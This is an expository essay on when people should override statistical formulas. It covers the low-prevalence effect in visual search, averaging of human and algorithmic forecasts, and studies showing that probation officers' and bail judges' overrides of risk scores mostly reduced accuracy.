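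### Missing what is rare

Much of the evidence on noticing comes from visual search, in which people look through images for a target, such as a T among Ls or a knife in an X-rayed bag. Laboratory experiments usually put a target in half of the images. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) made targets rare, as they are in airports and clinics. According to a later paper, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

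Kunar, Rich and Wolfe write that when targets are rare, searchers may give up too soon, demand stronger evidence before they report a target, or respond "absent" by mistake. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people from the general public and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention.

Broken-leg cues are many different facts, each very rare, much like the rarest items in the mobile game Airport Scanner. Players inspect simulated X-rays of luggage for 78 forbidden items, 30 of which each appear less than 0.15% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science reported in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* that players spotted those 30 items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The figures come from about 200 million trials, far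 more than any laboratory could run, but the rare and common items were different objects, so some of the gap may reflect how hard they were to see. Mitroff and Biggs, who analysed the game in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, point out that mammography has a similar pattern. About 0.5% of screened women have cancer, but one sign of it, a distortion of the breast tissue's structure, appears in fewer than 0.05% of cases.

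Professionals miss rare targets too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the ordinary screening work of 14 hospital radiologists. They spread these over nine months, so that only about 1% of all the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers.

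The two settings differed in more than prevalence, because the laboratory readers knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues doubted that this explained the result, since radiologists should try harder when they think a real patient is involved. The false alarm rates leave some doubt about this. The radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. In signal detection theory, the usual model for such tasks, performance depends on how well people can tell targets from other things and how much evidence they want before reporting a target. If the laboratory readers had only wanted less evidence, the drop in misses from 30% to 12% should have raised false alarms to about 42%, under the simplest version of the model. They may therefore also have been better at telling cancers from healthy tissue, although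 50 healthy cases, each read once in the clinic, give only a rough estimate of the false alarm rate.

The wider literature suggests that people miss rare targets because they want more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, possibly because journals published striking results more readily, so the true effect could be smaller than the pooled average.

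Reluctance is partly sensible when targets are rare, and it can help someone who can override a formula. Suppose the clinicians in the therapy example became stricter, catching only 50% of true exceptions instead of 80% but wrongly overriding 2% of ordinary cases instead of 5%. Their overrides would then reduce the number of correct predictions by about 49 per 10,000 patients instead of 168. Trying to make people notice more risks increasing false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's team tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that helped was mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

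### Searching an image and reading a file

The professor's doctor told the sociologist about the broken leg, so the sociologist didn't have to search for it. A probation officer reading a 60-page file is more like the radiologist. Most files contain nothing that would overturn a formula's prediction, so the officer may come to expect nothing.

Even so, the miss rates from these experiments should not be applied to case files. Airport Scanner players know the list of forbidden items, but nobody can give the officer a list of every fact that might matter, which should make broken-leg cues harder to look for. But a sentence saying that a man is now paralysed, unlike a faint shadow on a mammogram, may catch the reader's attention without any search.

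A closer comparison is what doctors call an incidental finding, something important that they were not looking for. *How did I miss that?* (Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill, 2017) gives the example of a radiologist who misses a broken rib while looking for pneumonia. The researchers developed a laboratory task to study such errors. Someone who reads a file to fill in a risk score has a similar problem, because they are looking for the items on the form.

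Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023), in *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*, caution against treating all misses alike. An officer might skip the page with the decisive sentence, read the sentence without taking it in, or take it in and think it unimportant. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* makes a similar distinction between cancers the radiologist did not perceive and those the radiologist saw but did not think suspicious enough to call the woman back. Better attention would help with the first group, but the second depends on judgment.

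### Deciding that a fact is decisive

Experts may notice the right things and still combine them poorly when making a judgment. Dawes and colleagues describe a 1972 study by Einhorn, in which pathologists examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that had until then been untreatable. The pathologists rated nine features of each slide and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the pathologists' ratings of the features modestly predicted survival.

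Colin Camerer and Eric Johnson asked in *The Process-Performance Paradox in Expert Judgment* (1991) how experts can know so much and predict so badly. Part of their answer was that experts, unlike formulas, look for special combinations of facts and use many broken-leg cues. If experts used these cues well, they should often beat formulas that ignore them. They seldom do, so either the cues are less decisive than experts think, or experts lose what they gain from the cues by handling ordinary facts badly.

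An expert also has little chance to learn which cues to trust. If 50 different cues each occur in one case in 1,000, a caseworker who decides 500 cases a year will see about 25 instances of them annually, enough to feel familiar with exceptions. But she will see any particular cue only once every two years on average. After a decade she will have about five examples of each, too few to tell whether a cue is right 60% of the time or 95%.

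People may drop a good rule even when they know how good it is, as participants did in the baseball study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen. The researchers chose a rule with 70% accuracy to match Goldberg's rule for telling neurosis from psychosis, because they wanted to see whether a quite different task gave the same result.

A person who follows a rule that is right 70% of the time should expect about six errors in 20 cases, and may be tempted to try to pick them out. Reversing the rule in six cases chosen without real insight lowers the expected number of correct predictions from 14 to 11.6 (14 × .70 + 6 × .30).

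Hindsight makes such insight seem easier than it is. Dawes and colleagues argue that people confuse explaining an outcome with predicting it. After Jones's therapy fails, his clinician can look back and pick out Jones's problem with his mother as the cause. He is unlikely to look for patients who had the same problem and did well. To predict failure, he has to ask how often therapy fails among all patients with that problem, including those who did well.

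When exceptions are rare, people may start to count milder cases as exceptions. Caruso and colleagues discuss experiments by Levari and others in which people sorted items one at a time into categories without a sharp boundary. When one category became rarer and participants received no feedback, they began to put milder examples into it. The participants were not overriding a formula, but "exceptional case" also lacks a sharp boundary. A caseworker who goes weeks without seeing a decisive fact might start to treat a lesser one as grounds for an exception. If so, the same person could overlook decisive facts in long files and also give too much weight to minor facts that are easy to see.

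### Why overrides teach so little

People could correct these tendencies if they learned how their overrides turned out, but they often don't find out. Dawes and colleagues question how many clinical psychologists follow up clients years later to check their prognoses. Even those who do may not have written down exactly what they predicted, and people tend to remember a past prediction as closer to what happened than it was. A clinician who was fairly sure that Jones would fail may, after learning that he did well, remember having had doubts.

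Sometimes a decision removes the evidence that would show whether it was mistaken. In the Pennsylvania parole study, the board decided 743 cases and granted parole in 84.7% of them. Nobody could observe how the other 114 or so prisoners would have behaved if released then. A board member who overrides a favourable prediction because a man seems dangerous will therefore not learn whether he would have reoffended. If she overrides an unfavourable prediction and releases a man, she may hear about it if he is arrested again, but she will hear nothing if he isn't.

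The form of feedback also matters. In their pooled search experiments, Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every image made searchers even more reluctant to report rare targets. They attribute this to the feedback mostly confirming that nothing was there. Summaries after a block of images had no reliable effect, though that result rests on a single publication. In sorting tasks, feedback after each item stopped people from widening the rare category. Telling clinic staff the outcome of every case might likewise reduce false exceptions but make staff slower to act on true ones. The clinic would do better to report separately how often the formula was wrong in the cases staff overrode and what they failed to notice in the cases they left alone.

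### Moving too much and too little

Someone who has found a decisive fact still has to decide how far to depart from the formula. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, propose that people tend to make their own estimate, look at the algorithm's, and settle on a point between the two. The weight they give each stays about the same from case to case, whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't.

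Suppose a formula predicts sales of 100 units for each of two products, and a manager always gives equal weight to its prediction and her own guess. She knows nothing unusual about the first product and guesses 80, so her final forecast is 90. Actual sales are 100, so she has added an error of 10 to a correct prediction. For the second product, she has learned that the only factory has burned down. She correctly guesses 0, but her final forecast is 50 because she still gives the formula half the weight when she should have set it aside.

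The table gives the errors for different ways of forecasting.

| Way of forecasting | Error in the ordinary case | Error in the broken-leg case |
|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0 | 100 |
| Manager's guess alone | 20 | 0 |
| Equal weights | 10 | 50 |
| 65% formula, 35% manager | 7 | 65 |
| Formula, unless the manager knows a decisive fact | 0 | 0 |

The fourth row uses a weight from an experiment. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants made forecasts, saw advice and revised their forecasts over 32 rounds. When the advice came from a single source, participants gave it an average weight of 0.65 in their final forecasts if the source was a company's AI system, and 0.55 if it was a personal AI system or a human expert. These averages over many rounds do not show whether individuals kept the same weight throughout. But if the manager moved from equal weights to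 65% on the formula in every case, the error would be smaller for the ordinary product and larger for the one whose factory burned down.

Someone might pick up the habit because averaging often works. If 5% of products are broken-leg cases like the second one and the rest are like the first, the average squared error is 500 for the formula alone, 380 for the manager's guess alone and 220 for the equal mixture. The mixture does best because it avoids the largest errors, which squaring penalises heavily. A manager who measured error this way would correctly conclude that averaging beats either prediction alone, but she could have avoided every error by using her own guess for the 5% and the formula for the rest.

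A better constant weight would not solve the problem. If only 1% of products are broken-leg cases, the weight on the manager's guess that minimizes average squared error is about 20%. With that weight, she would predict 80 units for the product whose factory has burned down.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested their idea in an online experiment in which people forecast demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. Participants leaned towards a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

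### When a disagreement contains new information

Ilan Yaniv and Robin Hogarth argued in 1993, in *Judgmental versus Statistical Prediction*, that whether people or statistical models predict better depends on how much contextual information there is and whether both have it. A person who has information that a model lacks may add a great deal to the model's prediction. On this view, it makes little sense to give an expert the same weight in every case. A manager who knows about the fire deserves almost all of the weight, but she deserves almost none if she has seen only the sales figures that the formula uses.

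Her guess of 80 for the ordinary product came from those sales figures. The gap between 80 and 100 therefore comes from weighing old information differently, and averaging the two estimates counts that information twice. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper by the economists Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, who found that radiologists gave an AI system's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading. The radiologists also made the double-counting mistake, because they failed to allow for the overlap between the two. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls this mistake correlation neglect and includes it in a model of when AI advice improves or worsens people's decisions.

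In fact-checking experiments, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people gave a formula too little weight mainly because they overrated the precision of their own information, rather than because they distrusted the formula. Telling people how accurate a formula is may therefore have limited effect, as it did in the baseball study.

Telling people which facts the formula already uses may help more. When Balakrishnan and colleagues did this in a second experiment, without explaining how the algorithm combined the facts, prediction error fell by 25%. A manager who knows that the formula includes last month's sales but nothing about factories can work out which of her reasons for disagreeing are not already in it.

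A third experiment encouraged participants to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information, which reduced error by 34%. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* uses mathematical models to support a similar approach, in which people are asked how much to adjust the formula's forecast for what only they know, instead of being asked for a complete forecast. For the ordinary product, the manager would answer "nothing", leaving the forecast at 100. For the other, she would answer "down by 100". In the models, this approach has an advantage because people's judgments contain random error, and a complete forecast adds the error from weighing the ordinary facts again. The manager still has to know which of her facts are decisive, since a rumour of a fire could lead her to ask for the same reduction.

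## Overrides of risk scores in probation

US federal probation officers override a formula thousands of times a year, and researchers at the federal courts' administrative office have compared those overrides with later arrests. The formula, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, estimates how likely someone on probation, or on supervised release after prison, is to reoffend. An officer scores 15 items on criminal history, education and employment, substance abuse, social networks and attitudes. The total, from 0 to 18, puts the person at one of four levels: low (0–5), low/moderate (6–9), moderate (10–12) or high (13 or more). The level guides how closely the officer supervises the person.

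*Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) describes the rules for departing from the score. An officer can make a "policy" override if the person belongs to one of four groups: people convicted of sex offences, persistently violent people, people with severe mental illness, and young people with extensive criminal histories. An override for any other reason is "discretionary", and the officer must justify it in writing. A supervising officer has to approve both kinds, and overrides should be relatively rare, according to the judiciary's guide. The rules don't require the reason for either kind to meet Meehl's four conditions.

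### Accuracy before and after

Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, studied 259,571 people whom officers first assessed between August 2012 and July 2017. Officers overrode the score for 27,480 of them, or 10.6%, and about 99% of these overrides raised the person's risk level. The overrides increased the number of these people at the high level from 33 to 17,001.

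The researchers then looked for any new arrest within 24 months, not counting breaches of supervision rules. For the people whose risk level an officer had changed, they calculated the AUC twice, once for the original levels and once for the officers' levels.

| Type of override | People | AUC of original levels | AUC of officers' levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All overrides | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
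| Sex-offence policy | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policies | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The AUC fell almost automatically to 0.51 under the sex-offence policy, because officers put 93% of this group at the high level and so left nearly everyone with the same rank. In almost nine out of ten pairs of one person with a new arrest and one without, both were at the same level, and the AUC counts each tie as half a success. It would still have been close to 0.5 if everyone in the group had been as dangerous as people with high scores. The figure shows that the score's information about differences within the group was lost under the policy, but not whether officers were wrong to move the group as a whole.

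To find that out, we need to compare the people whose risk level officers changed with those whose level they kept. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten had done this for 58,524 people assessed in 2012 and 2013, most of whom are probably in the later study too. The table gives the share with a new arrest within 12 months, with the number of people in brackets.

| Level set by the score | Level unchanged | Moved to low/moderate | Moved to moderate | Moved to high |
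|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% (17,881) | 3.6% (928) | 4.8% (358) | 4.2% (1,272) |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% (21,593) | – | 12.6% (787) | 10.8% (1,157) |
| Moderate | 21.0% (10,197) | – | – | 21.0% (907) |
| High | 32.0% (3,350) | – | – | – |

An officer who moves someone from low to high should have a fact that raises the person's risk of arrest within a year from about 4% to about 32%. The fact need not make an arrest nearly certain, since only about a third of people at the high level were arrested within a year. The people whom officers moved from low to high had an arrest rate of 4.2%, almost the same as low scorers whose level officers did not change. For violent offences, the rate was 0.6% in both groups, compared with 8.7% for people who scored high.

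Overrides did less damage to the system as a whole than the drop from 0.67 to 0.56 suggests, because officers left about nine in ten people at their original level. The AUC for everyone, calculated from the numbers in the table, fell from about 0.70 to about 0.67. The damage was greater at the high level, where overrides doubled the number of people from 3,356 to 6,686 and lowered the arrest rate from 32% to about 22%, barely above the 20% at the moderate level. Officers could no longer rely on the high label to find the most dangerous people.

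### How many of these were broken legs

Just over half of the overrides in the 2020 study followed a policy, and most of those followed the policy on sex offences. A conviction for a sex offence is an objective fact, but the policy applied to a whole class of people, much like a stop item in a questionnaire. The conviction was also a poor predictor of new arrests. Of the people whom officers moved to the high level under this policy, 13.8% were arrested again within two years.

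The policy's defenders could say that it was never a prediction. Officers were supposed to place these people at the high level while investigating how dangerous each one was, then lower the level for those who did not need it. Cohen and colleagues report that many officers also considered sex offenders untreatable and doubted that a general score could work for them. Later research found that the score did predict their rearrests, and that many of them had lower arrest rates than other people under supervision. The judiciary has since told officers to finish a thorough background investigation before assigning a level.

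Discretionary overrides are a better place to look for broken-leg cues, because each one needed a written reason. The researchers could classify the reasons for 11,502 of them. The most common was substance abuse, at 25.1%, followed by mental health problems (14.2%), failure to comply with supervision (12.4%) and a violent history or tendency (12.4%). More than half of the reasons concerned things the score already measured, such as drug problems, criminal history and employment. Another 36% should have been recorded under one of the policies.

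Some officers may have known more than these headings suggest. "Substance abuse" could mean that an officer had private information, such as that a man with two points for drug problems had overdosed twice that month. But the arrest rates give little evidence that officers often had such information. Officers moved most of the low scorers in the discretionary group up one level, and the people who ended up at low/moderate had an arrest rate of 7.6%. That was close to the 7.4% rate for everyone in the group who had scored low, and well below the 20.6% rate for those who had scored low/moderate. Cohen and colleagues suspect that officers thought the score gave too little weight to some problems and so counted them a second time.

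Other overrides had little to do with risk. Officers cited electronic location monitoring in 8.9% of the classified cases, apparently because it takes up a lot of their time. In *Betting Against the Odds*, Frechette and Lussier (2023) looked for patterns in overrides among 15,744 adult offenders in Quebec and concluded that practitioners use them when they think the predicted risk doesn't match how a case needs to be managed. An officer may have good reason to see someone more often without thinking that they are likely to be arrested. But if the only way to arrange this is to raise the person's risk level, the record will show a higher risk than either the formula or the officer predicted.

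### Whether closer supervision prevented the arrests

An officer whose overrides look mistaken could argue that the people she moved up really were dangerous, and stayed out of trouble because she watched them more closely. People moved up did get more supervision and treatment. In the 2016 data, officers had an average of 1.1 contacts a month per low scorer, including contacts with people such as employers and relatives. For low scorers whom officers had moved to high, the average was 3.1, close to the 3.3 for people who had scored high. Courts' contractors provided treatment to 55% of low scorers with an override, compared with 10% of those without.

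In the 2020 study, Cohen and colleagues answer that the overall arrest rate did not change. It was 15.0% whether they grouped the 27,480 people by their original or adjusted levels. This cannot count against the officer's defence, because both figures describe the same people and the same arrests. If closer supervision had prevented a thousand arrests, both figures would be lower by the same amount. Testing the defence would require a comparison with what these people would have done under ordinary supervision, which nobody observed.

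A matched comparison in the study comes closer to answering the question. The researchers paired 25,180 people who had an override with the same number who did not, matching them on their scores on each part of the assessment, age, race, sex and judicial district. With supervision level held constant, the estimated odds of arrest were 57% lower for people with an override.

That result is weaker than it sounds, because the analysis controls for the risk level after the override. A man with a score of 7 whom an officer moved to high risk is, in effect, compared with people who scored 13 or more. We would expect him to have lower odds of arrest even if officers had chosen people at random and supervision made no difference. The result confirms that people with overrides did not behave like others at their new level, but it doesn't show why.

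Comparing people who began at the same level is more useful. The coefficients in the study imply that matched people without an override had arrest rates of about 6% at low risk, 18% at low/moderate and 29% at moderate. Among people with an override, the rates by original level were 7.0%, 18.7% and 27.9%. Either the officers' concerns did little to predict who would be arrested and the extra supervision changed little, or the officers spotted real dangers and supervision removed almost exactly the extra risk. Matching cannot show which explanation is right, because it makes people alike only in the facts the researchers have, and they don't have the officers' private information.

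The second explanation holds only if supervision greatly reduces arrests. If the low scorers whom officers moved to high had really belonged there, supervision would have had to cut their arrest rate from 32% to 4.2%. Yet people who scored high had slightly more contacts, and 32% of them still had a new arrest. For those moved from low to low/moderate, supervision would have had to cut the rate by two-thirds, from 10.9% to 3.6%, with an increase in contacts from only 1.1 to 1.6 a month. A smaller effect is harder to rule out. Supervision may have lowered some low scorers' risk from 6% to 4%, but a risk of 6% would not have justified moving them to the high level.

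A 2012 change in federal policy gives some further evidence. The judiciary told officers to spend as little time as possible on low-risk people. According to *The Supervision of Low-Risk Federal Offenders* (Cohen, Cook and Lowenkamp, 2016), the median number of monthly contacts with low-risk people in their first six months of supervision then fell from 2.2 to 1.7. The share of low-risk people arrested within a year also fell, from 6% to 4%. Arrest rates fell among moderate- and high-risk people too, so the policy probably did not cause the improvement, but less supervision did not lead to an obvious rise in arrests. The reduction of half a contact a month was much smaller than the change that followed many overrides, and officers could still use an override to supervise anyone who worried them more closely.

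Closer supervision may even do harm. The same article cites research in which low-risk people reoffended more under intensive programmes, perhaps because the programmes introduced them to higher-risk people or disrupted their jobs and relationships. If that happened here, some overrides helped to cause the arrests that officers predicted, and the officers' levels look more accurate than they should. The clearest test would be to record officers' proposed overrides and then randomly choose which to carry out.

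### Studies from Canada and of young people

Many Canadian agencies use versions of a formula called the Level of Service inventory. Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021), in *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, studied 40,539 people in Ontario. Assessors overrode the formula's risk level in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of these overrides raised it. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. The rate of overrides also varied by gender, race and type of offence.

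The federal research counted arrests of any kind, but an officer who moves a sex offender to the high level is presumably more worried about another sex offence than about shoplifting. An earlier Canadian study measured sexual reoffending separately. In *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism*, Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) found that the formula predicted new sexual offences by sex offenders with an AUC of .74, even though only 3.73% of them committed one. According to Cohen and colleagues, assessors overrode the formula for 35.1% of the sex offenders and 15.1% of the others, and these overrides made its risk levels less accurate for every type of reoffending the study measured, including sexual offences.

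In *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk*, whose title refers to Meehl's example, Guay and Parent (2018) report that assessors overrode the formula for 237 of 3,646 people in Canada (6.5%). Unusually, more of these overrides lowered the person's risk level (144) than raised it (93). The AUC among the 237 still fell after the overrides. Upward and downward overrides had different results, so the combined figure is a poor guide to either, but it does show that overrides can be inaccurate even when they are rare and mostly downward.

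Studies of young offenders have reached similar conclusions, although override rates vary widely. *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2023) examined the use of the youth version of the Level of Service inventory with 597 young people in Quebec. Practitioners overrode the score in 32.5% of cases, nearly always to raise the risk level, and their overrides did not improve the inventory's predictions. They were more likely to raise the level for young people with worse ratings for criminal history, friends, personality and attitudes, all of which were already in the score.

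*Clinical Override Use With the Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory* (Schmidt, Killen and colleagues, 2024) examined the same formula. Probation officers overrode it for 10.8% of 1,259 young people, and prediction for that group fell to the level of chance. Officers were more likely to step in when a young person was near the top of the moderate range. An officer might reasonably see such a case as borderline, so that a wrong override would do little harm, but officers' judgment did not help even there. In Ohio, according to McCafferty's *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument*, professionals changed the risk level of 7% of about 11,000 young people. The adjusted levels predicted slightly less well than the original ones, but the difference could be due to chance.

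The most recent synthesis, *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025), covers 21 studies of eight formulas. In the studies that analysed people with overrides separately, the pooled AUC was .674 before the override and .593 after it. The adjusted levels still predicted reoffending better than chance, but less well than the levels they replaced. Like the federal AUCs, the pooled figures may partly reflect policies that put nearly everyone in a group at the same level. Reoffending was also measured among people who had already received the supervision that went with the new level.

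### Overrides that lower the risk level

Orton and colleagues give the example closest to a broken leg in this literature. A woman scores as high risk but is physically incapacitated, so her assessor should lower her risk level. Facts that make a new arrest nearly certain are much harder to think of than facts that make one nearly impossible, so Meehl's argument mostly supports downward overrides, which federal officers hardly ever made.

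The few downward overrides that officers made look better than the rest. In the 2020 study, officers moved 175 people who had scored low/moderate or higher down to the low level, and 9.7% of them, or about 17, had a new arrest within two years. At the 18.7% rate for people with overrides who had scored low/moderate, about 33 of them would have been arrested. The gap is too large to be due to chance alone. Closer supervision can't explain it either, since a downward override normally means less supervision. However, officers may have chosen people just above the cut-off, in which case the score itself would account for some of the difference. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten also found that people whom officers moved down had arrest rates close to those of their new level, but they warned that the numbers were very small.

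If a score is well calibrated, officers should find reasons to move people both up and down. If 11% of people at the low/moderate level are arrested within a year, any fact that picks out a higher-risk group leaves the others with a lower average risk. The numbers moved up and down need not be equal, because a large increase in risk for a few people can balance a tiny decrease for many. But when nearly every change is upward, officers seem to be acting out of caution instead of correcting the score's errors. The Government of Canada's *Exploring inconsistencies between actuarial measures and final decisions* mentions a proposed standard under which 5% to 15% of final ratings would differ from the score, half of them higher and half lower. The federal override rate falls within that range, but the overrides are far from evenly split between higher and lower ratings.

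Evidence that overrides improve predictions is scarce. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of the RisCanvi formula that Catalonia uses before releasing prisoners, cites work by Portela and colleagues as showing that assessments are most accurate when trained professionals follow a structured approach but can overrule the model. This result supports overrides only if the professionals' final ratings were more accurate than the model's own, not just more accurate than ratings made without a model. The paper also mentions reports that prosecutors have opposed parole by citing a prisoner's high RisCanvi score after a team of evaluators had lowered it and given reasons.

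Cohen and colleagues do not recommend banning overrides, despite their findings. Officers who could not change a risk level might adjust their answers to the 15 items until the score gave the level they wanted, or might supervise a low-risk person as if the person were high-risk. Either would be harder to detect than an override with a written reason. The researchers would prefer officers to use overrides sparingly, and they note that developers of such formulas have suggested limiting them to 10% of assessments, or even 2% to 3%. Nobody has worked out the best rate.

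## Overrides by bail judges and hiring managers

A bail judge decides whether a defendant goes free or stays in jail until trial. Researchers can check a probation officer's overrides against later arrests, but they can't observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, just as they couldn't for the prisoners refused parole in Pennsylvania. Court records can therefore show that a judge was too lenient with a defendant, but not that she was too harsh.

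The records also don't show why a judge departed from the formula. She may think a defendant is more or less dangerous than his score implies, or she may accept the score but tolerate more or less risk than the formula's designers did. An override tests her ability to spot exceptions only when she disagrees with the score.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed a method that deals with both problems. They applied it to 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic US city.

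### The court and its formula

The city's formula adds up points for facts such as a defendant's age at first arrest, earlier arrests and convictions, pending charges, and whether he is on probation or parole. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The recommendation is detention for defendants with a 6 for new arrests, about 16% of the total, and release for everyone else, sometimes with regular check-ins.

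The judge sees both scores and the recommendation in a report prepared by a pretrial officer. The report also contains private information, such as details of the charge, whether the defendant is homeless, and any concerns the officer has. Judges usually decide from this report before the hearing, which takes place by video and lasts less than five minutes. By law, they may consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct, which means missing a required court date or a new arrest before the case ends.

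Judges overrode the formula in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. So about 45% of the overrides were lenient, whereas overrides by federal probation officers almost always raised the risk level.

Overrides this common cannot all be based on rare facts, and many may not reflect any disagreement about risk. Of the defendants whom judges released against the formula's recommendation, 29% committed misconduct. A judge could accept that figure and still think it too low to justify jail.

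### Comparing a judge with the formula

Angelova and colleagues first hold the number of releases constant. If a judge releases 80% of her defendants, they compare her with a version of the formula that releases the 80% with the lowest scores. Her effect on accuracy is

(misconduct rate among the people she released) − (misconduct rate among the same number of people with the lowest scores).

A judge who overrides the formula only because she wants to release more or fewer people will still release those with the lowest scores, so the difference will be zero. It will be positive if she predicts misconduct less accurately than the formula and negative if she predicts it more accurately.

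The court records contain the first rate but not the second, because judges detained some of the people with low scores. Angelova and colleagues estimate the second rate by comparing judges. Judges work in rotating shifts, so which judge handles a defendant arrested at a particular time and place is close to random. Judges therefore see similar defendants, but some release nearly all of the low scorers and others release fewer. For each judge, the researchers plot the misconduct rate among released low scorers against the share of low scorers released. They fit a straight line and extend it to the point where a judge would release all low scorers.

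In an invented example, three judges each handle 1,000 randomly assigned defendants, 800 with low scores and 200 with high scores. Judge A releases 70% of her low scorers, and 8% of those she releases commit misconduct. Judge B releases 80% of his, with a misconduct rate of 9%, and Judge C releases 90% of hers, with a rate of 10%. The misconduct rate rises one point for every ten-point rise in the release rate, so extending the trend to 100% gives a rate of 11%. If the formula released all 800 low scorers, about 88 would commit misconduct.

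Judge C also releases 80 high scorers, which brings her total to 800, the same as the formula's. Of the people she releases, 72 of the 720 low scorers and 32 of the 80 high scorers commit misconduct. Her overall rate is 104 in 800, or 13%, compared with 11% for the formula. She has some insight into which low scorers to detain, since 16 of those 80 (20%) would have committed misconduct, twice the rate among the low scorers she releases. But the high scorers she releases in their place have a rate of 40%.

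If we ignored the detained defendants, we would estimate the formula's misconduct rate from the low scorers whom the three judges released. That rate is about 9%, so Judge C would seem four points worse than the formula instead of two.

In the real court, Angelova and colleagues repeated the calculation for nine score cut-offs, at which the formula would release between 69% and 100% of defendants. They joined the results with straight lines to compare every judge with the formula at that judge's own release rate.

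### How the judges did

On average, the misconduct rate among the people judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the formula at the same release rates. That is about 15% higher, or roughly 300 more offences a year. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the formula and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random.

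In the abstract of their 2025 article in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Angelova and colleagues repeat that 90% of judges did worse than the formula and 10% did better, and write that "most" made overrides no better than random. The more exact figures of 2.4 points and 69% come from the 2023 working paper.

The 90% includes a correction for chance. Before the correction, 76% of judges had higher misconduct rates than the formula. Some judges decided a few hundred cases or fewer, so their rates are unreliable. The correction in effect pulls these rates towards that of the average judge, who did worse than the formula, so it raises the share of judges who did worse. A second correction method gave 92%.

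The comparison with random release is much less certain than the 2.4-point gap between judges and the formula, which is almost five times its standard error. If judges had released defendants at random, the misconduct rate among those released would have been about the same as for all defendants, which the researchers estimate at 14.7%. The actual rate was 15.9%. Taken literally, these figures imply that only about 9% of the people judges detained would have committed misconduct, so the judges were jailing the safer defendants. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one point, so 15.9% is well within the usual margin of error. If that were the true rate for all defendants, those detained and those released would have been equally risky on average.

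### What the better judges seem to know

The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show exactly which ones beat the formula. Angelova and colleagues put 43 judges in a weaker group because each had at least a 90% probability of being worse than the formula. The other 19 formed a stronger group, which probably includes some who were no better than it. When one judge's estimated misconduct rate relative to the formula's was one point higher than another's in early cases, it was on average about 0.7 points higher in later cases. The differences between judges were therefore not just luck, and past results can help a court identify its better judges.

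The two groups overrode the formula about equally often and for people with similar scores. They also gave similar weight to the facts in the formula. For example, both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release a defendant who was already on probation or parole than an otherwise similar defendant with the same score who was not.

To look for the effect of private information, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict each group's release decisions using only the facts in the formula. The model imitates judges who follow their usual habits consistently and know nothing else about the defendant. The researchers then estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the judges had made the predicted decisions at the same release rates. The table gives the differences in percentage points, and negative numbers mean less misconduct.

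| Group | Model of the judges, compared with the formula | Judges, compared with the model of them | Judges, compared with the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 stronger judges | +0.2 | −1.7 | −1.5 |
| 43 weaker judges | +0.7 | +2.8 | +3.5 |

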